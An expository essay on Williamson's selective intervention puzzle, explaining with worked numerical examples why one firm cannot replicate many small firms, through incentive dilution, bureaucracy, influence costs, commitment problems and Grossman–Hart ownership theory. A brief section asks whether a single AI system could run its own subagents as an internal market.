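# Williamson's selective intervention puzzle and whether one agent can contain a market

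## The puzzle: why one large firm cannot do all that small firms do

Selective intervention means leaving the units of an organisation to act as independent firms would, and overriding them only when doing so yields a net gain. The American economist Oliver Williamson used this idea to pose a puzzle about the size of firms. If an owner could run a company this way, one company could buy up the whole economy, leave nearly everything alone, intervene only where coordination helps, and do at least as well as the market did. No company has come close to doing this. Economists have spent some forty years studying what prevents it, and their answers bear on the newer question of whether a single artificial intelligence could get the benefits of competition by making its own parts compete.

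### Why firms exist, and why there is more than one

Williamson took the problem over from Ronald Coase, a British economist who encountered it as a student in 1931. Coase's teacher held that prices did all the coordinating an economy needed, and many Western economists thought Lenin's plan to run Russia as one big factory was impossible. But Coase (1991) recalled in *The Institutional Structure of Production* that the West had factories too, some extremely large, and that managers did the planning inside them.

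In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms pay managers, even though prices coordinate well, because using a market is costly. Buyers and sellers have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract saves some of that bargaining, but a buyer often cannot know years ahead exactly what he will want, so the contract sets only limits and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase called the relationship a firm when one party directs another within such limits. For example, a workman in a firm moves from department Y to department X because his boss orders him to, not because relative prices have changed.

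If organising work inside a firm removes costs, Coase asked, "why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He offered three possible reasons. As a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost the entrepreneur more to organise. He may also make more mistakes and put people and machines to less valuable uses. Finally, workers or other suppliers may charge a large firm more because small firms offer them other advantages. A firm therefore grows until one more transaction costs as much to organise inside it as on the open market or inside another firm. On this account, better management makes firms larger. The telephone could make them larger or smaller, because it lowers the cost of both giving orders at a distance and buying on the market.

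Economists call the first two reasons "diminishing returns to management", which is more a label than an explanation. *The limits of firms* (Williamson 2009, reprinted from his 1985 book) quotes Frank Knight's complaint in 1921 that economists often mentioned the subject but hardly ever studied it. The limits on a manager's time also explain only why a big firm cannot direct everything, not why it should have to. A manager with no time to run another business could still buy it and leave it alone.

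### What a merger gains: pipelines and tankers

Coase gave little guidance on which activities belong inside one firm. Later economists' best clue was asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one trading relationship. A specific investment exposes its owner to hold-up, because the other side can demand better terms once he has sunk money into something he cannot move elsewhere.

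Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the danger with a numerical example. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day and running it costs another $1,500, so he just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 for the same service, and the press would fetch only $1,000 a day if he moved it elsewhere. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim hard times and cut his offer to a little over $3,500. The printer does best to accept, and loses nearly $2,000 a day. The printer can also threaten the publisher, because a newspaper must not miss an edition and he can claim that expensive breakdowns have occurred. Written contracts give only limited protection because courts are slow and either side can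 use the delay to put pressure on the other. People who foresee these threats keep standby equipment they would not otherwise need, or choose machines that are passable for any customer instead of machines well suited to one.

The same paper contains an oil example, and Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, teaches with a simplified version of it. One well is in the desert and sends its oil to a refinery by pipeline. Another is by the sea and sends it by ship. In the desert, the well, the pipeline and the refinery are worth little without one another. An independent pipeline owner could push the price at the well down towards the cost of pumping, and raise the price at the refinery to that of the next-best crude. Nobody who foresaw this would drill. If one firm owns all three, the problem disappears. By the sea, the tanker can load elsewhere and the well can call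 another ship, so separate firms manage well. Crémer reports that 90% of his graduate students see which case calls for a merger.

Some evidence suggests that real companies see it too. Klein and colleagues cite an industry study in which Jane Atwood and Paul Kobrin found that oil companies' shares in pipelines closely tracked their output of crude. Natural gas is an awkward case, since gas pipelines look economically similar yet often had independent owners. Klein and colleagues offer a plausible but ad hoc explanation, that price regulation served the same purpose as a merger, and cite a colleague's statement that gas companies were much more integrated before regulation.

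All of this concerns the benefit of merging. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that an owner must weigh this benefit against the cost of administering more assets, and they assume that the cost does not vary systematically with how specific the assets are. That assumption is enough to predict where mergers will happen, but it does not explain the cost. Without a cost, the refinery ought to own the tanker as well, because even a small benefit would justify the merger.

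### The argument in steps

Williamson pressed exactly there. Why can a large firm not do whatever a collection of small firms can do, and then something more? The clearest version comes from Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. A firm buys its supplier.
2. The new owner tells both managers to carry on as they did when they were separate, for the same rewards. Williamson called this replication. The merged firm now earns at least what the two firms earned apart.
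3. The owner overrides the managers only when she expects a net gain from coordinating them. Whatever those occasions bring in comes on top.
4. So the merged firm never does worse than the two separate firms, and sometimes does better.
5. The same reasoning covers the next supplier, and the one after that. Repeat it often enough and one firm runs the whole economy.

The third step asks for very little. Crémer suggests that a shared parking lot would do.

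An obvious reply is that a specialist supplier achieves economies of scale by serving many customers, and a buyer would lose these economies by making the part for itself. Williamson answered that the buyer can acquire the specialist and instruct it to keep serving the market as before, which preserves the economies of scale.

But the conclusion is plainly false, and Williamson himself never believed it. Every firm makes some of its own inputs (a restaurant that stews carrots usually peels them), but Crémer points out that no firm makes all of them, and that by 2010 information technology was allowing firms to outsource more work than ever before. Competition law blocks some large mergers, but it can't be the whole reason firms buy from outsiders, since many restaurants too small to interest any regulator buy their carrots ready peeled. The conclusion follows from the steps, so at least one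 of them must be false, and the argument is useful for finding out which.

### A worked example

Suppose a man owns and manages a small firm that supplies parts to one customer. He can cut his costs by 50 by reorganising the workshop, but this would take a winter of long evenings, and he would not do the work for less than 30. He is the residual claimant, the person who keeps what is left after all agreed payments, so the whole 50 is his. He makes the effort and comes out 20 ahead.

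Now the customer buys his firm and keeps him on as manager. Coordinating the two production schedules would bring in another 10.

| Arrangement | Does he make the effort? | Saving minus effort | Gain from coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate firms | Yes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Merged, old incentives intact | Yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Merged, manager on a fixed salary | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |

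Williamson's steps lead to the second row, but a real merger may end in the third. On a salary, the manager would bear the 30 himself and receive none of the 50, so he would stay home in the evenings, and the merger would lose 20 to gain 10. Economists call his old reward as owner a high-powered incentive because it rose and fell closely with his own results, and they call a salary low-powered.

Whether merging is worthwhile depends on the size of the coordination gain. If the gain had been 25 instead of 10, it would have exceeded the 20 lost through reduced effort. On Crémer's reading, Williamson explains the pattern in the oil fields the same way: the gain from merging grows with asset specificity but the damage to incentives does not, so the refinery merges with the pipeline but not with the tanker.

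But the new owner could keep paying the manager the 50 instead of putting him on a salary. The puzzle is why she does not, or why he would not believe her if she promised to. Williamson's answer starts from the fact that she now keeps the accounts.

### Two places where the argument can break

Crémer separates two readings of what goes wrong, and they damage different parts of the conclusion.

On one reading, the owner cannot keep her interventions selective. Scott Masten, summarising Williamson, describes managers whom ownership draws into interfering even when the two units together gain nothing by it. Suppose the supplier still makes his effort, but the owner's good interventions bring in 10 and her bad ones cost 12. The total falls from 20 to 18, so the merger was a mistake. But an owner who knew this about herself, and was able to stop, might give up intervening altogether and get back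 to 20. The merged firm would then still never do worse than the separate firms, but it would no longer sometimes do better.

On the other reading, the merged firm cannot reproduce the old incentives. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts read Williamson as saying that no centrally managed organisation can give a division manager the rewards that an owner has. If so, the "never worse" claim also fails, and the firm can be in the third row of the table however restrained its owner is.

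Crémer says he will not always separate the owner's lack of restraint from her failure to reproduce the manager's incentives. They are hard to separate because the first causes the second once the manager foresees it. In the example, a manager who expects interference next year will doubt that he will ever receive the 50, so he will not spend the 30 this year. Crémer traces both problems to the owner's continuing to make decisions after the contract is signed.

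### "Can't" and "won't"

The economist Robin Hanson restates the puzzle without suppliers in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. His example starts with a dozen public companies. Each has its own chief executive, board and investors, publishes regular accounts, and pays its chief executive partly by results. Each then becomes a division of one large company. The same people run the divisions under the same incentives, with the same accounts as far as possible, and investors can buy tracking stocks, which are shares meant to follow a single division. The chief executive of the whole company looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise leaves them alone. Hanson thinks profit figures show that the largest firms are too big, though he does not give the figures. If he is right, the puzzle is why those firms do not reorganize themselves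 in this way.

He sorts the possible answers into two kinds. In "can't" answers, the second picture is unavailable because divisions cannot match the accounts, investor scrutiny or incentives of real firms, or perhaps because outsiders will not give a division manager the respect they give a chief executive. In "won't" answers, it is available but few chief executives will choose it.

Beer marketing offers one small piece of evidence that a large firm cannot do all that small firms do. In *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, Peter Klein (2006) noted how hard the marketers of Blue Moon, a craft-style beer, worked to hide that the giant brewer Molson Coors made it. He took this to mean that customers do not believe a corporate parent can leave a small subsidiary alone. He may be right, but drinkers who pay extra for a small brewery's beer may simply dislike big brewers.

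Hanson finds "won't" more plausible. In a company of truly independent divisions, the chief executive would have little to do and ought perhaps to earn less than the division managers, which would be awkward for someone who has higher status and appoints them. Firms that need active leadership should pay more for it, so when nobody is sure how much leadership a firm needs, its chief executive has a reason to look busy. Hanson admits that these problems do not sound insurmountable. All "won't" answers share this weakness, because shareholders stand to profit from replacing a meddling chief executive with a lazier one, and the answers have to explain why they so seldom do.

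The manager's doubt about next year doesn't fit neatly into either category. The owner is able to leave him alone on any given morning, but she may be unable to guarantee today how she will choose a year from now, and he has to decide about his 30 today.

### The same question for a single AI

In the AI version of the puzzle, a unified superintelligence takes the owner's place and its subagents take the managers' place. A unified superintelligence is a single AI system, far more capable than people, whose parts answer to one final decision-maker. Subagents are parts or copies of that system that pursue a task or score of their own and that the whole can overrule. The system could have its subagents bid against one another for computing time, let the winners' plans go ahead, and intervene only where doing so yields a net gain. If that works, a single agent can contain a market and never do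 worse than the market it replaced. Applying the puzzle to such a system is an inference from firms, since no published work seems to do so by name. Some answers to the puzzle rest on a chief executive's pay and status, which have no obvious counterpart in a machine, but a machine might well share the difficulty of guaranteeing today what it will choose next year.

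## Why incentives weaken inside a firm, and what bureaucracy adds

Williamson first explained the limits of firms in 1967, arguing that a firm loses control as it adds layers of managers because people distort reports and orders as they pass them along. He cited an experiment by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett in which eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl ended up as a recognisable cat. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) conceded that this does not solve the puzzle, because an owner who leaves a unit alone needs to hear little from it. He turned instead to how a manager's incentives change when someone else takes ownership of the business he runs.

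### The terms of the sale

To give selective intervention its best chance, Williamson designs the merger himself. A buyer acquires a supplier whose owner also manages it, and they agree on four things:

1. a price for the firm's assets;
2. a formula for the transfer price, which is the price at which the merged firm credits the supply division for what it delivers to the buying division;
3. that the former owner, now the division's manager, keeps its net receipts, meaning revenue minus operating costs, charges for the upkeep and wear of the equipment, and other expenses such as research;
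4. that he runs things as before, except that he accepts any change the buyer orders, on pain of dismissal.

Letting the supplier keep the receipts preserves his high-powered incentive, and his duty to obey produces the gain from merging. Williamson (1988) explains in *The Logic of Economic Organization* that independent firms have to bargain over a change of plan, which costs money and delays the change, while two divisions of one firm simply carry out the decision. In the worked example of the supplier and his workshop, the gain from merging is 10.

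The buyer's threat to dismiss the manager works only if the buyer can replace him. Williamson therefore assumes that the machines are specific to this customer but the manager's skills are not. If only the manager had the valuable knowledge, he would keep bargaining as if he had never sold, and owning his machines would gain the buyer nothing.

### Machines he no longer owns

While the supplier owned his machines, any damage to them reduced his own wealth. After selling them, he can still save on labour by running them hard, but he no longer bears the loss when they wear out and can leave the repairs to his successor. The charge for wear in his accounts stops him only if it tracks the actual condition of each machine, and, as Foss (2006) points out in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, the argument depends on wear being costly to measure.

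Suppose the manager in the worked example can add 10 to his receipts in this way, but doing so takes 25 off the value of the machines. When he owned them, he would have refused, because he would have lost 15 overall. Now he keeps the 10 and the buyer bears the 25. The merged firm still has the 20 from his evening work and the 10 from coordination, but it loses a net 15 on the machines, so the total is 15. The two separate firms earned 20, so the merger has made things worse even though the new owner kept every promise and never interfered unwisely.

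She can send inspectors. If inspection costs 12 and stops the abuse, the total comes to 18, which is still short of 20. If it costs 5, the total is 25 and the merger pays. The argument therefore needs inspection to be fairly expensive, and Williamson gives no figures for it. Reputation restrains the manager too, since few firms want to hire someone who ruins equipment, but Williamson thinks some managers will shrug this off if the gains are large and nobody can make them pay the money back. (He mentions the attractions of Swiss bank accounts.)

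New England factories tried something close to this arrangement, known as inside contracting, around 1900. The company supplied the floor space, machinery, materials and working capital, and it sold the product. Contractors hired and supervised their own workers and earned a negotiated piece rate. Williamson reports that the contractors neglected the equipment, favoured new methods that saved labour over methods that saved the company's materials, and held improvements back until after they had negotiated the next contract. Some also earned so much that the owners demanded better terms at renewal. Williamson presumes that these troubles, perhaps with others, explain why the system died out.

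### Accounts he no longer keeps

The manager is also at risk. He may accept a low price for his firm because the buyer promises him good receipts afterwards, and she may then dismiss him. Even if he insists on guaranteed employment, she can use the accounts to reduce his receipts, either by lowering the transfer price or by charging more of the firm's costs to his division.

Nobody can write a transfer-price formula that stays right forever, so somebody has to reset it. For a standard part, the two sides can look up the market price, but a part made on specialised equipment for a single customer has no market price. When the manager supplying it was independent, he could withdraw his machines if the customer offered too little. Now the buyer owns the machines and can "reassign" him if he rejects her terms. Overhead costs are even harder to allocate, because no market shows what share a division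 should carry, even if it makes a standard part.

In the worked example, the manager spends 30 in effort to save 50, so he needs to keep at least 60% of the saving. If the buyer resets the accounts after he has done the work so that he keeps only 20, he is 10 out of pocket and she has 30 that she had promised to him. The firm as a whole has lost nothing yet, because the reset only moves money between them. But the following winter he expects to get 20 for work that costs him 30, so he stays at home. The firm then loses the net gain of 20 from his work, while it gains 10 from coordination.

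A manager who merely suspects a squeeze may not start. The smaller the share of the saving the buyer promised him, the less suspicion it takes to stop him. If he is risk-neutral and she promised him the whole 50, he makes the effort unless he thinks the chance of ending up with 20 is above two in three. With a promise of 35, he gives up once that chance passes one in three.

Williamson takes a case of this kind from the economist Branko Horvat, who described a loss-making computer centre in a socialist enterprise. The enterprise's council agreed that the centre's members would share in any improvement on previous years. It expected little, but the centre's new manager was exceptionally able and the results were phenomenal. The council then declared the scheme inapplicable and distributed the surplus as it pleased. It argued that nobody had known the centre could do so well and that its members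 could not be allowed to earn more than everyone else. The centre went back to making losses. This is one anecdote, but it is telling because the people who broke the promise were not private owners enriching themselves.

### The retreat to a salary

A salary appeals to both sides because a salaried manager gains little by wearing out the machines and has less reason to worry about how the firm keeps the accounts. Williamson expects the merged firm to give up the shared receipts, pay the manager mainly by salary and check his work from time to time. The firm can then change its plans somewhat more easily, since the manager has less reason to resist. But it loses the extra effort he made as an owner, and better coordination makes up for that loss only where the assets are specific enough, as with the refinery and its pipeline.

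The difficulty is worst when the division has to come up with something new. Suppose the buying division suggests an improvement and the supply division spends money developing it. If the two were separate firms and the buyer asked for a "fair share" of the profits, the supplier would probably refuse. Inside one firm the same request sounds reasonable, and a large pay gap between neighbouring divisions causes resentment, so the gains get spread around, as do the losses when a project fails. Even if the owner leaves the accounts alone, she cannot easily prove it, so a suspicious manager still holds back.

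Williamson quotes a newspaper report on what large firms paid their employees for good ideas in the early 1980s. Eastman Kodak paid out $3.6 million in a year and estimated that the suggestions saved it $16 million, so the employees received about 23% of the saving. The manager in the worked example needs 60%. Most suggestions surely took much less work than the manager's winter of evenings, so 23% may have been enough for the ideas Kodak got, but it was probably too little to encourage ideas that required that much work.

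Some firms evidently knew that incentives weaken inside a firm. General Motors bought only 11% of Teknowledge in 1984, and explained that buying such a company outright would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg". Car makers also left sales to independent dealers. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, thought managers in large firms lacked the skill to haggle over a customer's old car. Williamson thinks they lacked the incentive, since an employee does not expect to keep the profit from a good trade and does not bear the full loss from a bad one.

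Williamson argues that two independent firms would have trouble getting the benefits of salaries by having the customer reimburse the supplier's costs and audit its books. The supplier can run up costs on equipment and training that help it win other customers, and then leave with both. Its employees also have good reason to hide waste from the auditor, since any cost he disallows comes out of their own firm's profits. An auditor inside a merged firm can hope for more help from employees, including hints about where waste is hidden. American manufacturers faced this auditing problem in the 1870s and 1880s, when they bought shares in one another's companies to inspect the books and police price-fixing agreements. They could not be sure that the books were accurate, and they eventually merged.

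Foss fairly objects to Williamson's talk of the impossibility of selective intervention, because the abuse of machines makes joint ownership costly whether or not the owner ever intervenes. The squeeze on receipts does involve intervention, since the owner breaks a promise by resetting a price. Foss also doubts that promises between firms are as reliable as Williamson implies. Where courts are weak, a firm may keep its promises to its own managers better than strangers keep theirs to one another, so he would expect more mergers in such countries.

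In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Milgrom and Roberts object that the argument depends too heavily on physical assets. Law firms and software companies have few machines to ruin, and their most valuable assets are the working relationships among their staff, yet they do not grow without limit either.

### Two tasks, one of which nobody can measure

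A salary can be the right choice even when nobody breaks a promise. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, start from the common objection that paying teachers by their pupils' test results would lead them to work harder at the basic skills the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

In their model a worker's pay is w = β + αx. The fixed part is β, and x is his measured performance, which is his effort plus a random error. The strength of the incentive is α. With a single task, the best choice for the firm is

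α = B′ / (1 + rσ²C″).

B′ is the value to the firm of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error, and C″ is how quickly extra effort gets harder for the worker. A firm should therefore reward results strongly if it can measure them accurately and its workers tolerate risk and respond readily to money.

Suppose the worker also has a second task that the firm cannot measure, and his cost depends only on the total attention he gives to the two. He gives his attention to whichever task pays more for the next hour. The unmeasured task pays nothing, so any α above zero pulls all his attention away from it. If the firm cannot do without that task, it should set α to zero and pay a flat salary, even if the worker does not mind risk. This result assumes that people on a fixed wage willingly do some work, an assumption many economic models leave out. When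 the two tasks compete less for his attention, some bonus may be worth paying, and the case for one is stronger if doing one task makes the other easier.

In a separate example of the effect, a manager on a salary runs a machine. He willingly works eight hours a day and divides them between production and maintenance as the firm asks. Each hour of production yields output worth 10, and two hours of maintenance a day prevent wear worth 40. He would need 5 to make up for the fatigue of a ninth hour of work, 7 for a tenth and 9 for an eleventh. The firm can measure output perfectly but not wear. It considers paying him a bonus of 8 for each hour's output.

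| Arrangement | Hours on output | Hours on care | Output | Wear prevented | Fatigue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, firm owns the machine | 6 | 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Bonus, firm owns the machine | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| Bonus, manager owns the machine | 8 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 12 | 108 |

The bonus raises measured output by two thirds but leaves the firm and the manager together 12 worse off. If he owns the machine, the same bonus works well, because he has his own reason to look after it. But the machine's value also changes for reasons he cannot control. If he would need more than 8 in compensation for that risk, he should be an employee on a salary. Otherwise he should be an independent contractor. A firm that buys out a contractor and keeps his old bonus moves from the bottom row to the middle one.

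Holmstrom and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what was left. Company-owned restaurants were nearly identical in other ways, but their managers typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on makers of electronic components, who used their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of in-house staff was how hard the firm found it to measure each person's sales. The need for specific training did not predict it, although Williamson's theory suggests it should.

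Firms can remedy this by giving production to one person and maintenance to another, and paying a bonus only to the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a firm should often design jobs this way, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The remedy fails when one person has to do both, as when the person running the machine can also wreck it.

### When the managers were already on salaries

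So far the merger has turned an owner into an employee. But many firms that come up for sale belong to scattered shareholders, and salaried managers already run them. If the supplier in the worked example was on a salary before the merger, he was already staying at home in the evenings. The merger then doesn't reduce his effort, and coordination brings in 10. Williamson sees that this revives the puzzle for every company with scattered owners, and he looks for costs that a merger would still add.

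One cost of a merger is weaker supervision. Shareholders of an independent supplier can see its results and step in when they get bad enough, but after a merger they see mainly the results of the whole group. Another cost arises because salaries are seldom fixed. Firms raise them when results have been good, so a manager still cares about his division's accounts, and after a merger the acquiring side has more say over how those accounts look.

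A merger also changes who gets promoted. An independent supplier has reason to promote people who bargain hard with the customer. In a merged firm, where the customer is a colleague, people who get along with everyone have the advantage. Williamson quotes Chester Barnard, an executive who wrote about management, on competent men who miss promotion because they "do not fit". The firm could declare that nobody from the supply division will ever be promoted to head office, but the division's managers might not believe it, and they would resent it if they did.

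Williamson admits that these effects are more speculative than those that follow when an owner sells his firm, and probably weaker. A merger can even strengthen incentives, because managers with nowhere to rise in a small company may find openings in a large one. These effects alone would not solve the puzzle for most big companies.

### The costs of bureaucracy

Williamson therefore turns to the habits of large organisations. He offers only a sketch of how bureaucracies fail, and complains that economists have studied market failures much more closely.

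Williamson begins with the "propensity to manage." Managers in good faith overrate their ability to handle complicated problems, even after events have proved them wrong. Some also use the firm's resources for their own purposes, which count for more inside a firm because money rewards are weaker there than outside. A firm that recognizes these tendencies can refuse any merger from which it expects only a small benefit. Williamson compares this to Odysseus, who had his men tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. An owner who expects to meddle later should therefore require a much larger benefit than a shared parking lot, which is enough to justify a merger in the puzzle.

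Forgiveness also weakens incentives inside a firm, though more subtly. A firm can look closely into its own divisions, so it can often tell bad luck from bad management, and it gives second chances. That is an advantage over a customer who simply changes suppliers, but people make extraordinary efforts when they know that no excuse will save them. An independent supplier whose costs rise unexpectedly usually has to absorb the increase, while a division can argue that it deserves relief. The firm also finds it hard to be patient with some divisions and harsh with others. It has good reason to work through difficulties with a unit it could not easily replace, but its employees would think it unjust to drop another unit at the first failure merely because the market offers many substitutes, so the firm is patient with both.

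Bureaucracy also encourages logrolling, the trading of favours. Managers who work together for a long time help one another, which is useful when a sudden change calls for goodwill and harmful when they support each other's bad projects. Williamson thinks logrolling also leads firms to keep running worn-out workshops. Suppose a firm makes a part in its own workshop for 80 a batch in running costs, plus 10 a batch for each of the workshop's four machines. The full cost is 120 a batch, and an outside supplier charges 100. When one machine wears out, its manager points out that the firm has already paid for the other three. Counting only the running costs and the new machine, a batch costs 90, which is less than the supplier's price. He makes the same argument each time another machine wears out. Each replacement looks sensible on its own, but the firm goes on paying 120 for a batch it could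 buy for 100. Managers have a strong motive to argue this way, because even a guaranteed job elsewhere in the firm may not come with the same status or prospects.

Williamson does not quantify any of these costs, but he says he would be surprised if the main limits on firms came from anything other than bureaucracy.

### Lobbying the person in charge

An owner who is modest about her abilities and has no private aims would meddle less, which might solve much of this problem. Milgrom and Roberts describe influence costs, which would remain even if the person in charge were honest and too intelligent to interfere without good reason. These costs arise from influence activities, the time and effort that people spend on swaying a superior's decisions instead of on production.

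Managers lobby the chief executive and try to improve her opinion of them because she can change their budgets, pay and jobs. She cannot refuse to listen, because the people a decision affects are often the ones who know the facts. So employees hold back awkward information and build up their credentials at the expense of their current work. They avoid risky projects that would be good for the firm, because failure would make them look bad. Even those who want nothing new have to prepare to defend what they have in case someone else asks for it.

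Two division managers might both want a budget that only one can have. The firm would earn 4 more if the budget went to the right manager rather than the other, but each spends working time worth 5 on lobbying for it. Even if the chief executive chooses correctly, the firm loses 10 in working time to gain 4. Choosing by coin toss would have lost it 2 on average.

A manager could announce that she will ignore all lobbying and punish anyone who tries it. Milgrom and Roberts assume that firms do this wherever it works, but often it does not, because the manager will later have good reason to break her own rule. In their example, a firm would like its workers to believe that it will promote whoever produces most, since that makes them all work hard. Once the year's work is done, however, the firm does best to promote whoever seems most suited to the new job, based on training and credentials.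 The workers expect this, so they spend the year improving their credentials. Economists say that such a rule is not dynamically consistent, meaning that the person who makes it will want to abandon it when the time comes to apply it. Milgrom and Roberts think that selective intervention as a whole has the same problem.

They test the idea on a merger that Williamson also describes. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, with almost 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200 employees and was known for bold exploration. Tenneco promised to run it as an independent subsidiary and offered its experienced explorers special pay and bonuses. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer run it as a separate unit. A Tenneco vice president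 said the company had to "ensure internal equity" and apply the same pay standard to everyone.

Milgrom and Roberts suggest two ways this could have happened. Tenneco's executives may have disbelieved the warnings and thought they could trim Houston's generous pay, or employees in other divisions may have envied that pay and made the exception hard to maintain. Only the second would be an influence cost, and the published facts do not settle which explanation is right. Rival oil companies were also offering geologists a share in the oil they found, so many might have left even if Houston had stayed independent.

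People also lobby across the boundaries between firms, and they lobby governments and courts. Milgrom and Roberts accept this and expect similar costs wherever anyone has discretion. They argue that a boundary between firms still reduces the problem because an outside authority can do less. A judge has to point to a rule and relies on written reports or formal proceedings. He can fine a company, but he cannot promote one of its managers or move another to a worse office, as a chief executive can. The chief executive also hears about the business every day in conversation.

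Since firms cannot forbid lobbying, they try to make it less rewarding. Some narrow the differences in pay between jobs, so that people care less about who gets which job. Large Japanese firms, as Milgrom and Roberts describe them, promoted mainly by seniority and offered lifetime employment to key decision makers, and could then consult their staff widely without inviting each person to lobby for himself. Other organisations restrict who may talk to the decision maker. Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own income, so that a professor gains little by arguing that the law school has more money. A company can also spin off a loss-making subsidiary whose managers keep asking head office for money.

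Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, proposes that an organisation should limit its managers' discretion most over decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected but little to the organisation. The allocation of offices would be an example.

Each of these limits also causes losses. Promotion by seniority sometimes puts the wrong person in charge, and an executive who stops listening to lobbyists also stops hearing what they know. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs too, because the firm would not accept them if nobody lobbied. The owner in the worked example faces the same choice. If she gives up the right to change her supplier's plans, he has no reason to spend time pleading with her about them, but she also loses the 10 she bought his firm to gain.

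## Why an owner's promise not to interfere is hard to keep

Most of the damage to a manager's incentives comes after the sale, when the new owner resets a price, listens to a lobbyist or forgives a failure. In his 2010 essay on the puzzle, Crémer argues that in all the successful answers, the owner keeps making decisions after she signs the contract and has no means of commitment, an arrangement that would bind her to her promise even when she would later gain by breaking it.

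In older contract theory, one person (the principal) offers a contract, and another (the agent) decides how hard to work or how much to produce. The contract then determines the agent's pay, and the principal has nothing left to decide, so she cannot interfere. If firms worked like this, the puzzle would have no answer, because an owner could offer her manager the same contract that a customer would have offered an independent supplier, and he would respond in the same way.

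Once the principal can act again, the manager has to anticipate what she will do next. The same written contract can then lead to different behaviour before and after a merger, because ownership either gives the principal new ways to act or changes which actions benefit her most.

Crémer says he first understood the issue from a 1997 paper by Fahad Khalil on auditing. In the worked example, the buyer could spend 12 on inspections to stop the manager running down the supplier's machines, which would otherwise cost her 25. But if he expects inspections and takes good care of the machines, inspecting wastes 12, so she will be tempted to stop. If an inspection that finds abuse lets her recover the full 25, it is worth paying for only when she thinks the chance of abuse is above 48%. A manager who works this out will abuse the machines some of the time. She could prevent that by binding herself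 to inspect every time, but the contract only gives her the right to inspect and doesn't require her to.

### Decisions that no contract can cover

Crémer calls Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) a first formal answer to the puzzle. Grossman and Hart complained that earlier writers had shown how separate firms exploit each other, but not why this should change when a self-interested owner becomes an equally self-interested employee.

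Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open. For example, a contract between a publisher and a printer may specify one print run and not mention a second. If the publisher then wants more copies, the owner of the press decides whether to print them. A firm that buys its supplier acquires these rights. It cannot then bind itself to use them only when there is a net gain, because an enforceable promise would have to describe the decisions in advance, and residual rights cover the decisions that nobody could describe.

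A longer contract would not solve this. Suppose a power station stands next to the coal mine that supplies it. Many impurities in coal could damage the boiler, and the two sides do not know which one will matter when they sign the contract. Ash later turns out to be the problem. If the power station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the coal has less ash. If the mine owns the power station, it can order a change to the boiler. The contract could have given the power station the right to choose where to dig, but it would have needed a similar clause for everything else that might go wrong.

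Their model has four steps:

1. The two managers sign a contract. It can settle who owns which assets and whether one pays the other a fixed sum, but it cannot settle anything about later production.
2. Each manager invests effort or money in the relationship. Each can see what the other has done, but neither could prove it in court.
3. Circumstances become clear, and the two bargain over how to use the assets. Bargaining costs nothing, and they split the gain from agreeing equally.
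4. If they fail to agree, the owner of each asset decides alone how to use it.

They always agree at the third step, so the fourth never happens. It still matters, because each manager ends up with what he would have had if the talks had failed, plus half of the gain from agreeing. His return on an investment is therefore

½ × (its return to him if talks fail) + ½ × (its return if they agree).

The worked example needs a small change to fit this. The manager's effort still costs him 30 and saves 50 if both sides run production in the best way, but nobody can write down in advance what the best way will be. If the talks fail and he owns the machines, he can run them as he likes and save 40. If the buyer owns them, she runs them to suit herself and his improvements save nothing.

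| Who owns the supplier's machines | His return if talks fail | His return if they agree | What he can expect | Does he make the effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | 40 | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| The buyer | 0 | 50 | 25 | No |

He makes the effort as long as he could save at least 10 without the buyer's agreement. After the merger he cannot, so he doesn't make the effort, and the two lose its net gain of 20.

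The merger has the opposite effect on the buyer's own investment. Suppose she can refit her plant for 12, and the refit brings her 20 if she and the supplier agree. While the supplier owns his machines, the refit is useless to her without an agreement, so she can expect only 10 from it and does not go ahead. Once she owns the machines, she could get 16 from the refit even without his agreement. She can now expect 18, so she refits. She gains 6, and the two together gain 8. The merger is still a mistake, because it gains 8 and loses 20. If the refit had cost 60 and brought in 100, or 80 without his agreement, the merger would have been worthwhile, because the gain of 40 would have exceeded the loss of 20.

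The party whose investment matters more should own the assets, which sometimes means the supplier should buy the customer. When both investments matter, Grossman and Hart expect separate firms to do better, with each side investing a moderate amount. An owner with too much control may also invest too much. Suppose a refit brings in 20 when the machines run in the way best for both sides, but 30 when they run entirely the owner's way. She can expect 25, halfway between the two, so she might pay 24 for a refit worth 20.

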